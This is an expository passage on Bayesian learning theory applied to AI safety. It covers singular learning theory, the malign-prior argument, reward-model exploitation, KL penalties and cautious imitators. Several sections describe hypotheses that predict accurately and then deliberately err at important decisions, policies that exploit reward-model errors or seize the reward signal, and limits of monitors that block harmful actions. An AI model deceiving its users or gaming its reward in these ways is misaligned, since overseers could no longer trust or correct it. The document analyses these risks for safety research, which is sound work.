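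Statisticians call such models singular, and the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has spent more than twenty years developing singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian learning for them. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Filan (2024) interviewed Murfet, one of the mathematicians who now apply the theory to modern networks. Murfet finds the rescaling of a and b uninteresting in itself, since nearly every setting of the weights allows it. He is interested in how some solutions leave more freedom than others. For example, a solution that doesn't use a hidden unit leaves some of that unit's weights free to vary.

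### Flat and sharp minima

The theory measures this freedom with the local learning coefficient (LLC). Take a network with one weight, w, and two possible shapes for the valley around its best value. In the sharp valley the loss exceeds its minimum by w², and in the flat valley by w⁴. The weights whose excess loss is at most ε then fill an interval of length

2ε^(1/2) in the sharp valley, and 2ε^(1/4) in the flat one.

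With ε = 0.0001, the sharp valley is 0.02 wide and the flat one is 0.2 wide. With ε = 0.00000001, they are 0.0002 and 0.02 wide, so the flat valley is now a hundred times as wide as the sharp one instead of ten. In general, the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the LLC, which is 1/2 for the sharp valley and 1/4 for the flat one. Halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to pick out weights that are good enough.

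"Flat" here describes how slowly a valley's volume shrinks as ε falls, rather than how wide the valley is. A valley of shape 100w² is ten times narrower than one of shape w², but both shrink in proportion to √ε, so both have an LLC of 1/2. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) makes this point against older work that measured a network's complexity by the curvature of its loss.

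With two weights, if the excess loss is w₁² + w₂², the good weights fill a disc of area πε and the LLC is 1. If the excess loss is w₁² alone, then w₂ is free and the LLC drops to 1/2. Murfet's rule of thumb is that when a loss looks locally like a sum of squares, its LLC is half the number of squares. The crossing lines correspond to the loss w₁²w₂². Its LLC is also 1/2, but the area has an extra factor that grows with the logarithm of 1/ε. The multiplicity m, a second number in the theory, accounts for such factors. It is 2 here and 1 in the other examples.

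### From volume to posterior weight

To find how much posterior probability a region U of weight space receives, multiply the prior φ(w) by the likelihood and add up over the region:

Z(U) = ∫ exp(−n ℓₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

Here n is the number of examples and ℓₙ(w) is the average loss on them, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The loss on an example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to it. The free energy of the region U is −ln Z(U), so a lower free energy means a higher posterior probability.

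Let L be the lowest loss in the region. Every weight setting in it has a likelihood of at most e^(−nL), which gives the free energy a term nL. What remains depends on how quickly the loss rises around the best weights. Weights whose excess loss is far below 1/n keep nearly all of that likelihood, and weights far above 1/n lose nearly all of it. The integral is therefore roughly e^(−nL) times the volume of weights with an excess loss below 1/n, and that volume is proportional to n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives

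free energy ≈ nL + λ ln n

Watanabe proved a rigorous version, in which the term after λ ln n is of order ln ln n. The λ ln n term replaces the (d/2) ln n term in Hutter's bound.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply this formula to two regions, one around a simple but misaligned solution and the other around a complex, aligned one. Let ΔL be the amount by which the intended solution has the lower loss, and Δλ the amount by which it has the higher LLC. Subtracting one free energy from the other gives

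ln(simplified : intended) ≈ Δλ ln n − ΔL n

The simplified solution is ahead as long as

n / ln n < Δλ / ΔL

Since n/ln n increases with n (for n above 2.7), the intended solution overtakes the simpler one in posterior probability at some critical sample size and stays ahead, provided its loss is lower.

| LLC gap (Δλ) | Loss gap in nats (ΔL) | Critical sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01 | 54,500 |
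| 50 | 0.001 | 671,000 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 1.4 million |
| 50 | 0.0001 | 7.9 million |
| 50 | 0 | none |

The LLC gap would be 50 if the intended solution had to fix 100 weights that the simplified one leaves free. The gaps are invented, because nobody has supplied measured ones for a pair of solutions like the corner rule and the cheese rule. Under the formula, the change is abrupt when ΔL is 0.001. The simplified solution has 99% of their combined probability about 5,000 examples before the critical size, and the intended solution has 99% about 5,000 examples after it. In a real sample, chance also shifts the point where the change happens.

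In the last row the two solutions tie, and more data of the same kind makes things worse, because each doubling of the sample multiplies the odds for the simplified solution by 2⁵⁰. For a learner with a fixed list of rules, unlike a network, the odds between tied rules stay at their prior values.

The loss gap depends on how common distinguishing examples are. In the noisy mazes, where one maze in a hundred is distinguishing, the gap is 0.0254 bits (0.0176 nats) per maze. If two regions of a network's weights made the same predictions as the two rules and had an LLC gap of 50, the critical sample size would be about 29,000 mazes, or about 4.3 million if only one maze in 10,000 were distinguishing. The learner with a 20-bit prior gap needed 790 and 79,000 mazes in the same two cases. The network would need more because the simplified solution's advantage from its lower LLC grows with the sample,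 reaching about 740 bits by the 29,000th maze, while the prior gap stays at 20 bits.

### Behind on new examples but ahead in the posterior

The simplified solution can keep the higher posterior probability long after it has become the worse predictor. According to Murfet's account in Filan, a learner that averages its predictions over the posterior has an expected loss on the next example of about L + λ/n. Apply this to each region separately. The simplified region has a higher L and the intended region has a higher λ, so they predict equally well when

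Δλ / n = ΔL

With gaps of 50 and 0.001, the intended region starts to predict better at 50,000 examples, but the posterior does not switch to it until 671,000.

The delay arises because the posterior depends on all of a region's predictions, including the early ones. A region's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gave each example, given the examples before it. When data are scarce, the intended region predicts badly because its extra parameters are still poorly determined. By the 50,000th example it is about 491 nats behind. After that it gains at most 0.001 nats per example, so it takes another 620,000 examples to catch up.

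In that interval, the Bayesian learner puts nearly all its posterior probability on the region that predicts worse. A designer who had one network from each region could do better by testing both on fresh examples, because that test compares only their current accuracy. But to run it, the designer must already have a network with the intended solution.

### What the formula leaves out

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues derive a critical sample size from the free energies by assuming that the smaller terms for the two regions cancel. Those terms include a constant for each region, which depends on the prior and on the steepness of the valley. The constants make no difference with unlimited data, but an idealised case shows how much they can matter when data is finite.

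Suppose the two solutions differ only in 100 weights. The simplified one ignores them. The intended one needs each of them at a particular value, and its loss rises by k times the square of any error. Let the prior for each weight be a bell curve with variance σ², centred on the value needed. The integral then has an exact answer, and the intended solution's penalty is

50 ln(1 + 2kσ²n) instead of 50 ln n

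The LLC gap is 50 whatever the values of k and σ². With a loss gap of 0.001, the critical sample size nevertheless varies widely:

| 2kσ² | Critical sample size |
|---|---|
| 1 | 671,000 |
| 0.01 | 417,000 |
| 0.0001 | 133,000 |
| 0.00001 | none, because the intended solution leads from the first example |

A small value of 2kσ² means that the prior already places the weights close enough, or that the loss hardly depends on them. In the last row the simplified solution is never ahead, although by the LLC formula alone it would stay ahead for 671,000 examples. The correction can also favour the simplified solution. If the intended solution needs each of the 100 weights to be two standard deviations from the centre of the prior, it loses another 2 nats per weight, and the simplified solution stays ahead for about 885,000 examples instead of 671,000.

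Murfet told Filan that in his group's experiments on a small model, the toy model of superposition, the constant term was "not insignificant" at the sample sizes they used. He also said that the lower-order terms are poorly understood in general, so theory alone can't establish that the posterior of a real network makes such jumps.

*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, an essay by a researcher who otherwise likes the theory, raises a more basic problem. The LLC describes the limit of unlimited data, where only the smallest excess losses matter, so a tiny change to the loss can change the LLC. Suppose the flat valley is really w⁴ + 0.0001w². Very close to w = 0, the second term dominates, so the LLC is 1/2, the same as for the sharp valley. But the second term dominates only when the excess loss is below about 0.00000002, which matters for samples of around 50 million or more.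 At a million examples, the posterior still behaves almost as if the LLC were 1/4, the value for the idealised valley w⁴, so the LLC of the true loss would give the wrong prediction.

The essay argues that there may be no idealised valley that works for large networks. In the worst case, the number of examples that guarantees the formula's accuracy grows exponentially with some power of the number of weights. In one example, a network learns addition on a clock face. The leading part of its free energy comes from the distribution of weights across all the neurons, and no single valley accounts for it. The other example approximates a large matrix as a product of two smaller ones. The theory gives a clean answer if the matrix's minor components are exactly zero, but in trained networks they decrease gradually, and the essay reports that the predicted dependence on n is then wrong. The essay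 omits most of the calculation for this example.

The comparison of free energies is exact, and neither example undermines it. For a while, the posterior will still prefer a region with slightly higher loss if it has a much larger volume of good weights. But the examples cast doubt on using a single number, fixed in advance, to calculate how long that preference lasts. In a reply to another critic, Murfet says that experiments have to decide whether the formula works at ordinary sample sizes. He reports that it worked surprisingly well at small n in the toy model, and leaves the question open for large language models.

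The formula also assumes that each solution is at a local minimum of the population loss. A network that follows the corner rule may be able to lower its loss by gradually giving more weight to the cheese. If so, the corner rule is not at a local minimum, and the calculation does not apply as it stands.

Even when both solutions are minima, comparing only those two can mislead, because there may be intermediate solutions. Suppose a third solution handles some of the distinguishing examples. It needs 50 more weights than the simplified solution, while the intended solution needs 100 more, so its LLC is 25 above the simplified solution's. Its loss is only 0.0002 above the intended solution's. The third solution becomes more probable than the simplified one at about 403,000 examples, and the intended solution becomes more probable than the third at about 1.8 million. At 671,000 examples, where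 the comparison of two solutions predicts a switch to the intended behaviour, the third solution has nearly all the probability.

The derivation does not establish what SGD does, and it also assumes independent examples. That assumption fails in reinforcement learning because the agent's actions affect what it observes next.

### What the local learning coefficient measures

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call the LLC a measure of complexity, but it can differ from description length. For example, a learner's hypotheses could be computer programs in which each symbol has a small probability of being misread each time the machine reads it. These probabilities are continuous, so they can serve as the learner's weights, and each program has an LLC.

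A symbol that the program uses normally adds 1/2 to the LLC, which fits the idea that longer programs are more complex. But suppose a program performs a step three times and takes a majority vote. One misreading then leaves the output correct, so a small probability of misreading barely raises the loss, and the loss surface is flatter in that direction. If a program gives the right output despite up to s misreadings of a symbol, that symbol adds at most 1/(s + 2) to the LLC. Tolerating one misreading therefore lowers the symbol's contribution from 1/2 to at most 1/3.

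When two programs have the same length and fit the data equally well, the posterior can therefore favour the one that tolerates errors. If the symbols' contributions to the LLC simply add up, 120 protected symbols contribute at most 40 and 100 unprotected ones contribute 50, so the longer program counts as simpler. This result is about an artificial learner, and it is unknown whether neural network training favours error correction. Still, the example shows that intended behaviour with a long description need not have a high LLC, since the LLC may be lower if the behaviour is robust.

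There is a kind of description length that the LLC does track. Urdshals and colleagues consider a sender who wants to transmit a dataset to a receiver who knows the network's architecture. The sender first transmits a setting of the weights, then the data in a code based on the network's predictions. More precise weights take longer to send but shorten the rest of the message. The best compromise is a precision at which the extra loss is about 1/n. Compared with a code based on the true distribution, the message is then longer by

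λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n

nats, plus an amount that stays bounded as n grows. The LLC thus determines how much it costs to describe a solution by its weights, to a precision suited to the sample. The proof assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly. Since a simplified solution by definition doesn't, the theorem supports this reading for the intended solution more directly than for its rival.

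The same paper tests the idea on Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion weights. It compresses the models at different stages of training, for instance by storing each weight with fewer bits, and measures how far each model can be compressed before its loss rises by a set amount. Models with a higher estimated LLC were generally harder to compress. When compression meant storing weights with fewer bits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training.

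This is useful evidence because estimates of the LLC are hard to check. Researchers obtain them by making small random changes to a trained network's weights and recording how the loss responds. In networks without nonlinear steps, where the true value is known, the estimates are accurate at sizes up to 100 million weights, according to Murfet in Filan. For language models, he said in 2024, "we have basically no idea" whether the values are right, though he has more confidence in changes in the estimate during training. That confidence isn't enough for calculating a critical sample size, which depends on how much the LLCs of two solutions differ.

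If a model's compressibility is related to its LLC, compression might also affect which solution a deployed model uses. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that shrinking a model to fit on a phone or robot gives up some accuracy for lower complexity, which makes simpler solutions more likely. This is a conjecture. The Pythia results relate the LLC to how much compression a model tolerates, but they don't show that compression moves a model from one solution to another.

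### Skalse's criticism and the replies

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) argues that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise well from limited data. The theory connects the posterior to the local learning coefficient (LLC). Drawing conclusions about behaviour also requires assuming that solutions with a low LLC are simple in the ordinary sense, which the theory does not guarantee.

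To show this, he constructs a learner with 15 weights that fits polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Suppose a Bayesian learner sees one data point, x = 1 with f(x) = 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. Skalse ranks them by how many directions the weights can move in without changing the function. He says that x⁴ has the lowest local learning coefficient (LLC), so the learner prefers it to the simpler constant function, which most people would guess.

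The calculated LLC, however, is the same for all five functions if the data cover enough values of x to determine all five terms of the polynomial. Each term then contributes 1/2, whether its coefficient is a single weight or a product of several, for a total of 5/2. The functions differ in multiplicity, which is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant function, so the preference for x⁴ comes from the smaller ln ln n term, together with the constants. His conclusion still holds for this learner. If the prior draws each weight from a bell curve centered on zero with variance one, a product of five weights is usually close to zero, which makes a constant term of 1 harder to obtain than an x⁴ term of 1. The way the designer wrote the polynomial therefore determines which functions are easier to learn.

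Murfet replied under the post that the LLC measures how hard it is to represent something with a particular model's weights, and was never meant to measure a function's complexity independently of the model. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to explaining how a model with far more weights than examples can generalise at all, but that existing results are far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on real data. Skalse answered that this was exactly his criticism. He also called his polynomial artificial and said that a low LLC almost certainly does go with simplicity in actual neural networks.

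Skalse had also written that the theory ignores both the prior and the way weights map to functions. Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that the LLC depends on both, and on the data distribution. The polynomial shows that the two positions are compatible. Its odd preferences follow from how its weights map to functions, and we can derive them from the theory once we specify that map. But the general theorems apply equally to sensible and perverse maps, so we can't use them to determine which kind a neural network has.

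Skalse's own explanation is that in neural networks the map from weights to functions strongly favours simple functions, and that SGD roughly follows the posterior. Another reply notes that this is also incomplete, because any map that is simple to describe must give complex functions a small share of the weights, even if the learner generalises badly. Skalse would still need to explain why neural networks give a large share to so many of the simple functions that turn out to be useful.

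Skalse also objects that Watanabe's theorem requires the loss to be an analytic function of the weights, which is a strong smoothness condition that a network doesn't satisfy if its units cut off negative values. His example is a loss equal to the smaller of |x| and |y|. Its lowest points form a cross, and the most degenerate point is the centre, but a learner moving among the lowest points would spend most of its time out on the arms. He doesn't consider the lack of smoothness decisive, because smooth functions can approximate the cut-off, but the approximation may matter when applying a limit theorem to a finite sample.

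For the mouse, the cheese rule may even have the lower LLC. Some image-processing networks apply the same detector at every position in the picture, so finding cheese anywhere might take fewer weights than singling out one corner. The preference for low LLC would then favour the intended rule, and the same formula would predict no period in which the posterior prefers the simplified one.

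## How a small number of errors can still do harm

The guarantees for Bayesian learners limit the total or average error, but not how much harm a mistake does or when it happens. For a noise-free 30-bit rule, the expected number of mistakes is at most about 21. That limit is reassuring if each mistake is minor, but not if a single one could start a war.

The guarantee still allows a serious mistake. Suppose a rival hypothesis makes the same predictions as the true one for the first million cases and a different prediction for the next. If the rival's code is three bits shorter, it still has eight times the weight of the true hypothesis at that point, so the learner gives the wrong answer a probability of 8/9 on case 1,000,001. It then rules out the rival permanently. This mistake accounts for only 2.2 of the 20.8 nats the guarantee allows in total, and no test on the first million cases would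 have given any warning of it.

A rival like this normally needs longer code than the true rule, because it has to specify when the switch happens and what the new behaviour is.

### Hypotheses that err on purpose

In 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a possible way around that penalty, arguing that Solomonoff's prior may be "malign". *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) expands this claim step by step.

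The prior depends on the length of a program and ignores its running time. A program that runs a whole universe from simple laws can therefore be shorter than one that describes a single town. Some short programs presumably simulate universes in which intelligent life evolves. The beings there could work out that people elsewhere use this prior to make predictions. If they care what those people do, they have a reason to take control of the part of their universe that the program reads out as its prediction. They would then make accurate predictions to keep the program's weight in the posterior, and false ones when an important decision depended on the answer.

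Xu argues that a predictor that turns malign need not be more complicated than one that doesn't, because nobody has to write the betrayal into the program. The program contains only the laws and starting state that produce the simulated beings, and the betrayal follows from those beings' plans.

He also roughly estimates the sizes. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, takes about 6 bytes in the most favourable programming language. He adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for the instruction on where to read the output, which brings the total to 16, and he gives a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. Someone using the prior for an important decision would have at least a million bytes of observations, so a simulated universe would be a small part of any program that accounted for them. These figures are guesses, and the 8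 bytes are the least certain because nobody knows what pattern would produce intelligent life.

The simulated beings wouldn't need to predict well everywhere. They could concentrate on users whose version of the prior favoured their universe, and on the decisions that mattered, perhaps one in a thousand. Xu argues that civilisations with different aims need not cancel each other out. Weight falls exponentially with program length, so one simple universe could dominate any given version of the prior.

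In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) doubts the argument's assumption that there is a gap between the computing power needed to use the prior and the computing power needed to understand it well enough to control it. A commenter on the post replied that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same prediction problem differ enormously in efficiency, but conceded that a malign hypothesis has to run a more efficient algorithm than the predictor that contains it.

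The simulated programs may not be essential. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines an oracle, an AI that only answers questions and answers them honestly. People ask it whether, in ten years, their president will approve of having gone to war with neighbouring aliens or of having given in to their demands. The oracle calculates that simulations of such moments far outnumber real ones, and that the most likely simulators have values closer to the aliens'. In those simulations, the president will approve only if the humans give in. So the oracle recommends giving in, even though war would have turned out better in the real world.

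Matolcsi puts most of the blame on the question. Say the oracle is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, where giving in always earns approval and war never does. In the real world, war earns approval with probability 0.9 and giving in with probability 0.2. (The numbers are invented.) The overall probabilities of approval are then

war: 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, giving in: 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.992

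But a real decision affects far more than a simulated one. If it matters a million times as much, the weighted scores are 9,000 for war and about 2,001 for giving in, and the recommendation reverses. Asking for expected value instead of probability would remove much of the problem, if someone could supply the weights. In this version the simulators gain influence by running many copies, but under Solomonoff's prior one copy can be enough if its universe and its location in that universe have short descriptions.

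Wyeth used to reject the malign prior argument, as he explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). He thought that if a sound method of inference takes a simulation seriously, then we should too, and no attack has taken place. He changed his mind because Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that the learner is a computer inside the world it predicts. The learner's observations could have come from the middle of a star, so it takes extra bits to specify that they come from a machine on an inhabited planet. The manipulators' hypothesis needs fewer of these bits, since manipulators would target only decision-makers. Wyeth is unsure whether this saving is enough to offset the bits needed to describe the manipulators' universe.

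Wyeth lists many other obstacles. The manipulators' universe has to be simple, produce life fairly early and have spare computing power, and its inhabitants must care a lot about influencing other universes. They may also have to coordinate with rivals. Their hypothesis loses weight each time an important moment passes without interference, although he expects this to happen slowly. He finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

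A commenter on Wyeth's post suggests restricting the prior to programs below a certain length and running time, which makes the prior computable and still limits total error. The reply is that this limit doesn't help, because a program with its own goals could predict almost perfectly and choose when to be wrong.

It is uncertain how far any of this applies to real systems. Nobody can run Solomonoff's learner, and a network of fixed size has no room to simulate a universe. But according to a review published with Xu's post, the threat requires only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses phrased in terms of the learner's own observations, and enough reasoning power to work out what simulators might want. Christiano's *Better priors as a safety problem* also treats the implicit prior of neural networks as an alignment problem. No experiment supports extending the argument to networks,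 and the estimates of program length are too loose to settle even the ideal case.

### When an optimiser searches for errors

A model's mistakes can do harm without serving any purpose if another system searches for them. Developers often can't write down the reward they want, so they train a reward model to predict people's judgements, and then train a policy to get high scores from that model. The reward model can have a correct training objective, but any errors it still has after training on finite data become part of the policy's objective and make that objective wrong.

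Suppose one in 10,000 replies in the training data is harmful in a particular way. These replies have a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives them 1. It scores all other replies correctly, and the best of them has a reward of 0.8. The model's average error is 0.0001, and a test on 1,000 fresh replies has a 90% chance of including none of the harmful ones. But a policy that maximises the learned reward gives a harmful reply every time. Its regret, the amount by which its true reward falls short of the best policy's, is 0.8.

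This mismatch between error and regret has a simple limit. Let ε be the average error, and suppose that every possible reply makes up at least a share p of the training distribution. Then

regret ≤ ε / p

The policy picks a worse reply over the best one only if the model's errors on those two replies add up to at least the difference in their true rewards. Those errors contribute at least p times their total to the average error. If p is 0.0001, keeping regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.00001. For a million-bit reward rule with noise-free, right-or-wrong labels, the Occam bound would require about 69 billion examples, a thousand times as many as for an error of 1%.

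The limit is even less useful when the policy takes several steps. Ten steps with ten options each make ten billion possible sequences. At least one of them must have a training probability of one in ten billion or less, so the same guarantee requires an average error of no more than 10⁻¹¹. This is the worst case. Optimising against the reward model does little damage if its errors are small everywhere or its overestimates fall on good replies.

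There is some evidence that this damage occurs in practice. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Leo Gao and others in which a simple proxy reward closely matched a "real" one on the behaviour of the starting policy. As the proxy was optimised further, the real reward rose and then fell, roughly following a quadratic curve.

### Penalties for leaving familiar behaviour

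The usual precaution is to keep the policy close to a more familiar one. Developers of language models first train a base model to predict text written by people, then penalise a policy trained to maximise reward for its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model. This divergence is the evidence, averaged over the policy's own actions, that they came from the policy rather than the base model. If an outcome has probability p under the base model, a policy that always produces it has a divergence of at least ln(1/p).

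If the base model gives the harmful reply with probability one in 10,000, a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from the base model. A budget of 10 nats would allow that policy, whereas a budget of 1 nat would limit the harmful reply to about 15.5% of replies. If the base model never gives the harmful reply, no finite budget allows it.

But the base model only imitates the people whose behaviour the developers trust. If those people never take some action and the base model takes it in 0.5% of cases, the divergence of the trusted people from the base model is only 0.005 nats. Training reduces this divergence, so by that measure the imitation is excellent. A policy that copies the base model exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the trusted people, because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

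Cohen and colleagues prove a more worrying result for an imitator that uses Solomonoff's prior. Let E be an event that has never happened before. When it happens, there is a policy that earns close to the highest reward the learner's model of the world allows, and whose divergence from the imitator over its whole remaining run is, apart from a conversion of units, less than

K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d bits

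K(U) is the length of the shortest program for the reward being maximised, and K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises the event. In the third term, v is the reward the policy aims for and ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. To search for a plan worth more than v, the policy needs the product vξ. v can be any value below the maximum, so choosing it well may keep this term small. The constant d covers the code for the search.

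For each hypothesis about the trusted people, the proof constructs a second one in which they behave identically until E happens and then pursue the reward. The second hypothesis's program is longer only by the bits in the formula, say 30, so its prior weight is at least 2⁻³⁰ times the original's. Because E has never happened, both hypotheses have predicted all the data equally well, and the ratio is the same in the posterior. When E happens, the imitator must therefore assign a probability of at least 2⁻³⁰ to these people starting to pursue the reward. A policy that starts pursuing it then has a KL divergence from the imitator of about 21 nats in total, however long it continues.

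The imitator hasn't made an error here, because it has no data on what the trusted people do after E. On its own, it might make the switch about once in a billion times. The risk comes from an optimiser that searches for this rare behaviour. Because the switch is the only improbable part, simple behaviour is the most likely to follow it.

More imitation data barely helps. The amount of data doesn't appear directly in the formula, but K(E) rises with more data because fewer simple events remain that have never happened. However, Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

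The theorem is a concern only if getting near-maximal reward is bad. Cohen and colleagues argue that it often would be, since a capable agent might get the highest reward by taking control of the signal that delivers it. The theorem shows that the penalty would not prevent an agent from finding the policy, but it does not show that an agent will find it.

Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, another common measure, makes the problem worse. Only actions that maximise the imperfect reward then become more likely than under the base policy, even if the base policy perfectly copies the trusted one.

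To test whether something similar happens in practice, the researchers trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model from 2023, played the student and also served as the base policy. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a separate sentiment model rated the reply. Each episode ended at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The agent's architecture capped its total divergence over an episode at either 10 or 20 nats.

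The agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silent turns are short, so more of them fit into an episode. With a budget of 20 nats, most of the agent's divergence from the base model came in the first few turns, after which silence was a simple pattern that the base model predicted would continue. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more turns. With 10 nats, it could not keep the whole episode silent, but it used nearly all its budget to move toward silence.

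GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly gives empty replies in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent diverged more from the human data than from the base model, as the theory predicts. In longer episodes, the same total budget allowed less divergence per token, yet the share of empty replies was about the same with a budget of 10 nats and higher with 20. Cohen and colleagues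 conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

The experiment is small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which was discarded because the agent had learned too little. It involves one task, and no unprecedented event triggers the change. Silence is also simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment doesn't test whether reward-seeking policies are simple in general. It does support the claim that an optimiser can push an imitator into simple behaviour with little divergence.

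### Acting only where plausible hypotheses agree

Averaging over the posterior lets an optimiser exploit any hypothesis with a little weight. In 2022, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proposed an imitator that instead takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it. The imitator ranks hypotheses by posterior weight and counts one as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help.

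In the noisy-maze example, the corner rule began with odds of 20 to 1 and the learner has seen one distinguishing maze. In a second distinguishing maze, each rule gives the other's square a probability of 0.1. The minimum for each square is therefore 0.1, and the mouse asks for help the remaining 80% of the time. In an ordinary maze, the rules agree and the mouse never asks.

The guarantee is that the truth stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

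α < δ × (prior weight of the truth)

For 95% confidence in the maze example, α has to be below 0.0024. With α at 0.002, the corner rule can still block an action until the mouse has seen five distinguishing mazes, all correctly marked. A learner that uses only the most probable rule switches away from the corner rule after two such mazes.

This caution requires more data when the rules have longer descriptions. If the cheese rule takes 30 bits and the corner rule 10, α must be below about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. With average evidence, removing the corner rule then takes about 2,100 mazes, compared with 790 to overcome its head start. To choose α, a designer also has to know roughly how much prior weight the truth has. If the truth isn't among the hypotheses, no value of α gives the guarantee.

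Cohen and colleagues use this imitator to repair the KL penalty. As long as the truth is in the set, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted people would. A policy within b nats of the imitator is therefore also within b nats of the people. If the people would never take an action, the imitator gives it probability zero, and no policy with a finite KL budget can take it. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The twins that switch after an unprecedented event are still in the set, but now they can only cause a request for help.

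Such requests become rarer over time, since the sum over all time of the cube of the probability of asking is finite. There can still be many of them. A probability that falls as 1/√t meets this condition, yet it leads to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps, and the total keeps growing without limit. If nobody is available to answer, the agent has to stop. Cohen and colleagues also accept that keeping a system close to human behaviour may limit how far it can surpass people.

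A monitor could use the same set of hypotheses to limit the harm done by an agent that doesn't imitate anyone. For each action the agent proposes, the monitor would compute the probability of harm under every hypothesis in the set, and block the action if the highest probability exceeded a threshold. As long as the set contains the true hypothesis, the highest probability is at least as large as the real one, so a threshold of 1% keeps the real risk of each permitted action to 1% or less. Over a thousand permitted actions, though, risks of that size could add up to near-certain harm, so a long-lived agent would need a much lower threshold.

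A low threshold and a small α together could block almost everything new. For any unprecedented event, some hypothesis predicts that the world will behave as usual until the event and that disaster will follow. If the true hypothesis takes 30 bits and has nearly all the posterior weight, a version of it that adds such a disaster stays in the set whenever the exception adds fewer than about 34 bits. A commenter on Xu's post makes a similar complaint about a system that pauses whenever its motives conflict. If every small conflict stops the system, it never acts, but any tolerance for conflict may let malign hypotheses dominate because, in the commenter's view, they have vastly more weight than the true one.

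Nobody yet knows how to compute the cautious imitator for a realistic set of hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might approximate the set, but they hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities. The fifty image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained differed in how well they classified pixelated photographs, so training separate copies can expose some of the ways a solution might fail. But if every copy has learned the same simplified solution, their predictions will match and nothing will trigger a request for help.

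## Small networks compared with Bayesian predictions

The theorems describe posteriors, but engineers train networks with SGD. For small networks, researchers can estimate the posterior and compare it with the results of many SGD training runs.

Under idealised conditions, SGD would sample from the posterior. Langevin dynamics, a standard sampling method, moves the weights downhill on the loss and adds random noise at each step. SGD's steps are also noisy, because it calculates each one from a random batch of examples. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* points out that the two methods would coincide if SGD's noise were equally strong in all directions and stayed the same throughout weight space. The batch size and learning rate (the size of the steps) would also have to give the noise the right strength. Real networks are not guaranteed to meet these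 conditions.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant learning rate moves towards an optimum and then fluctuates around it. With suitable settings, the fluctuations resemble the posterior near that optimum. This doesn't help predict whether SGD will reach a simplified or an intended solution, because the two lie around different optima.

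### The simplicity bias of random networks

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, chose a task small enough to study in full. Their network receives seven yes-or-no inputs and gives one yes-or-no answer. There are 128 possible input combinations, so a string of 128 bits can describe any function, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded the function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity, K, by the length of its string after compression with a standard method.

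Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. The probability of a function falls roughly as

P(f) ∝ 2^(−aK)

so random weights do behave like a simplicity prior. The value of a matters a great deal, because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2ᴷ. If a is 1, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about as likely to produce a simple function as a complex one. If a is 0.9, complexity 120 is already about 1,000 times as likely as complexity 20.

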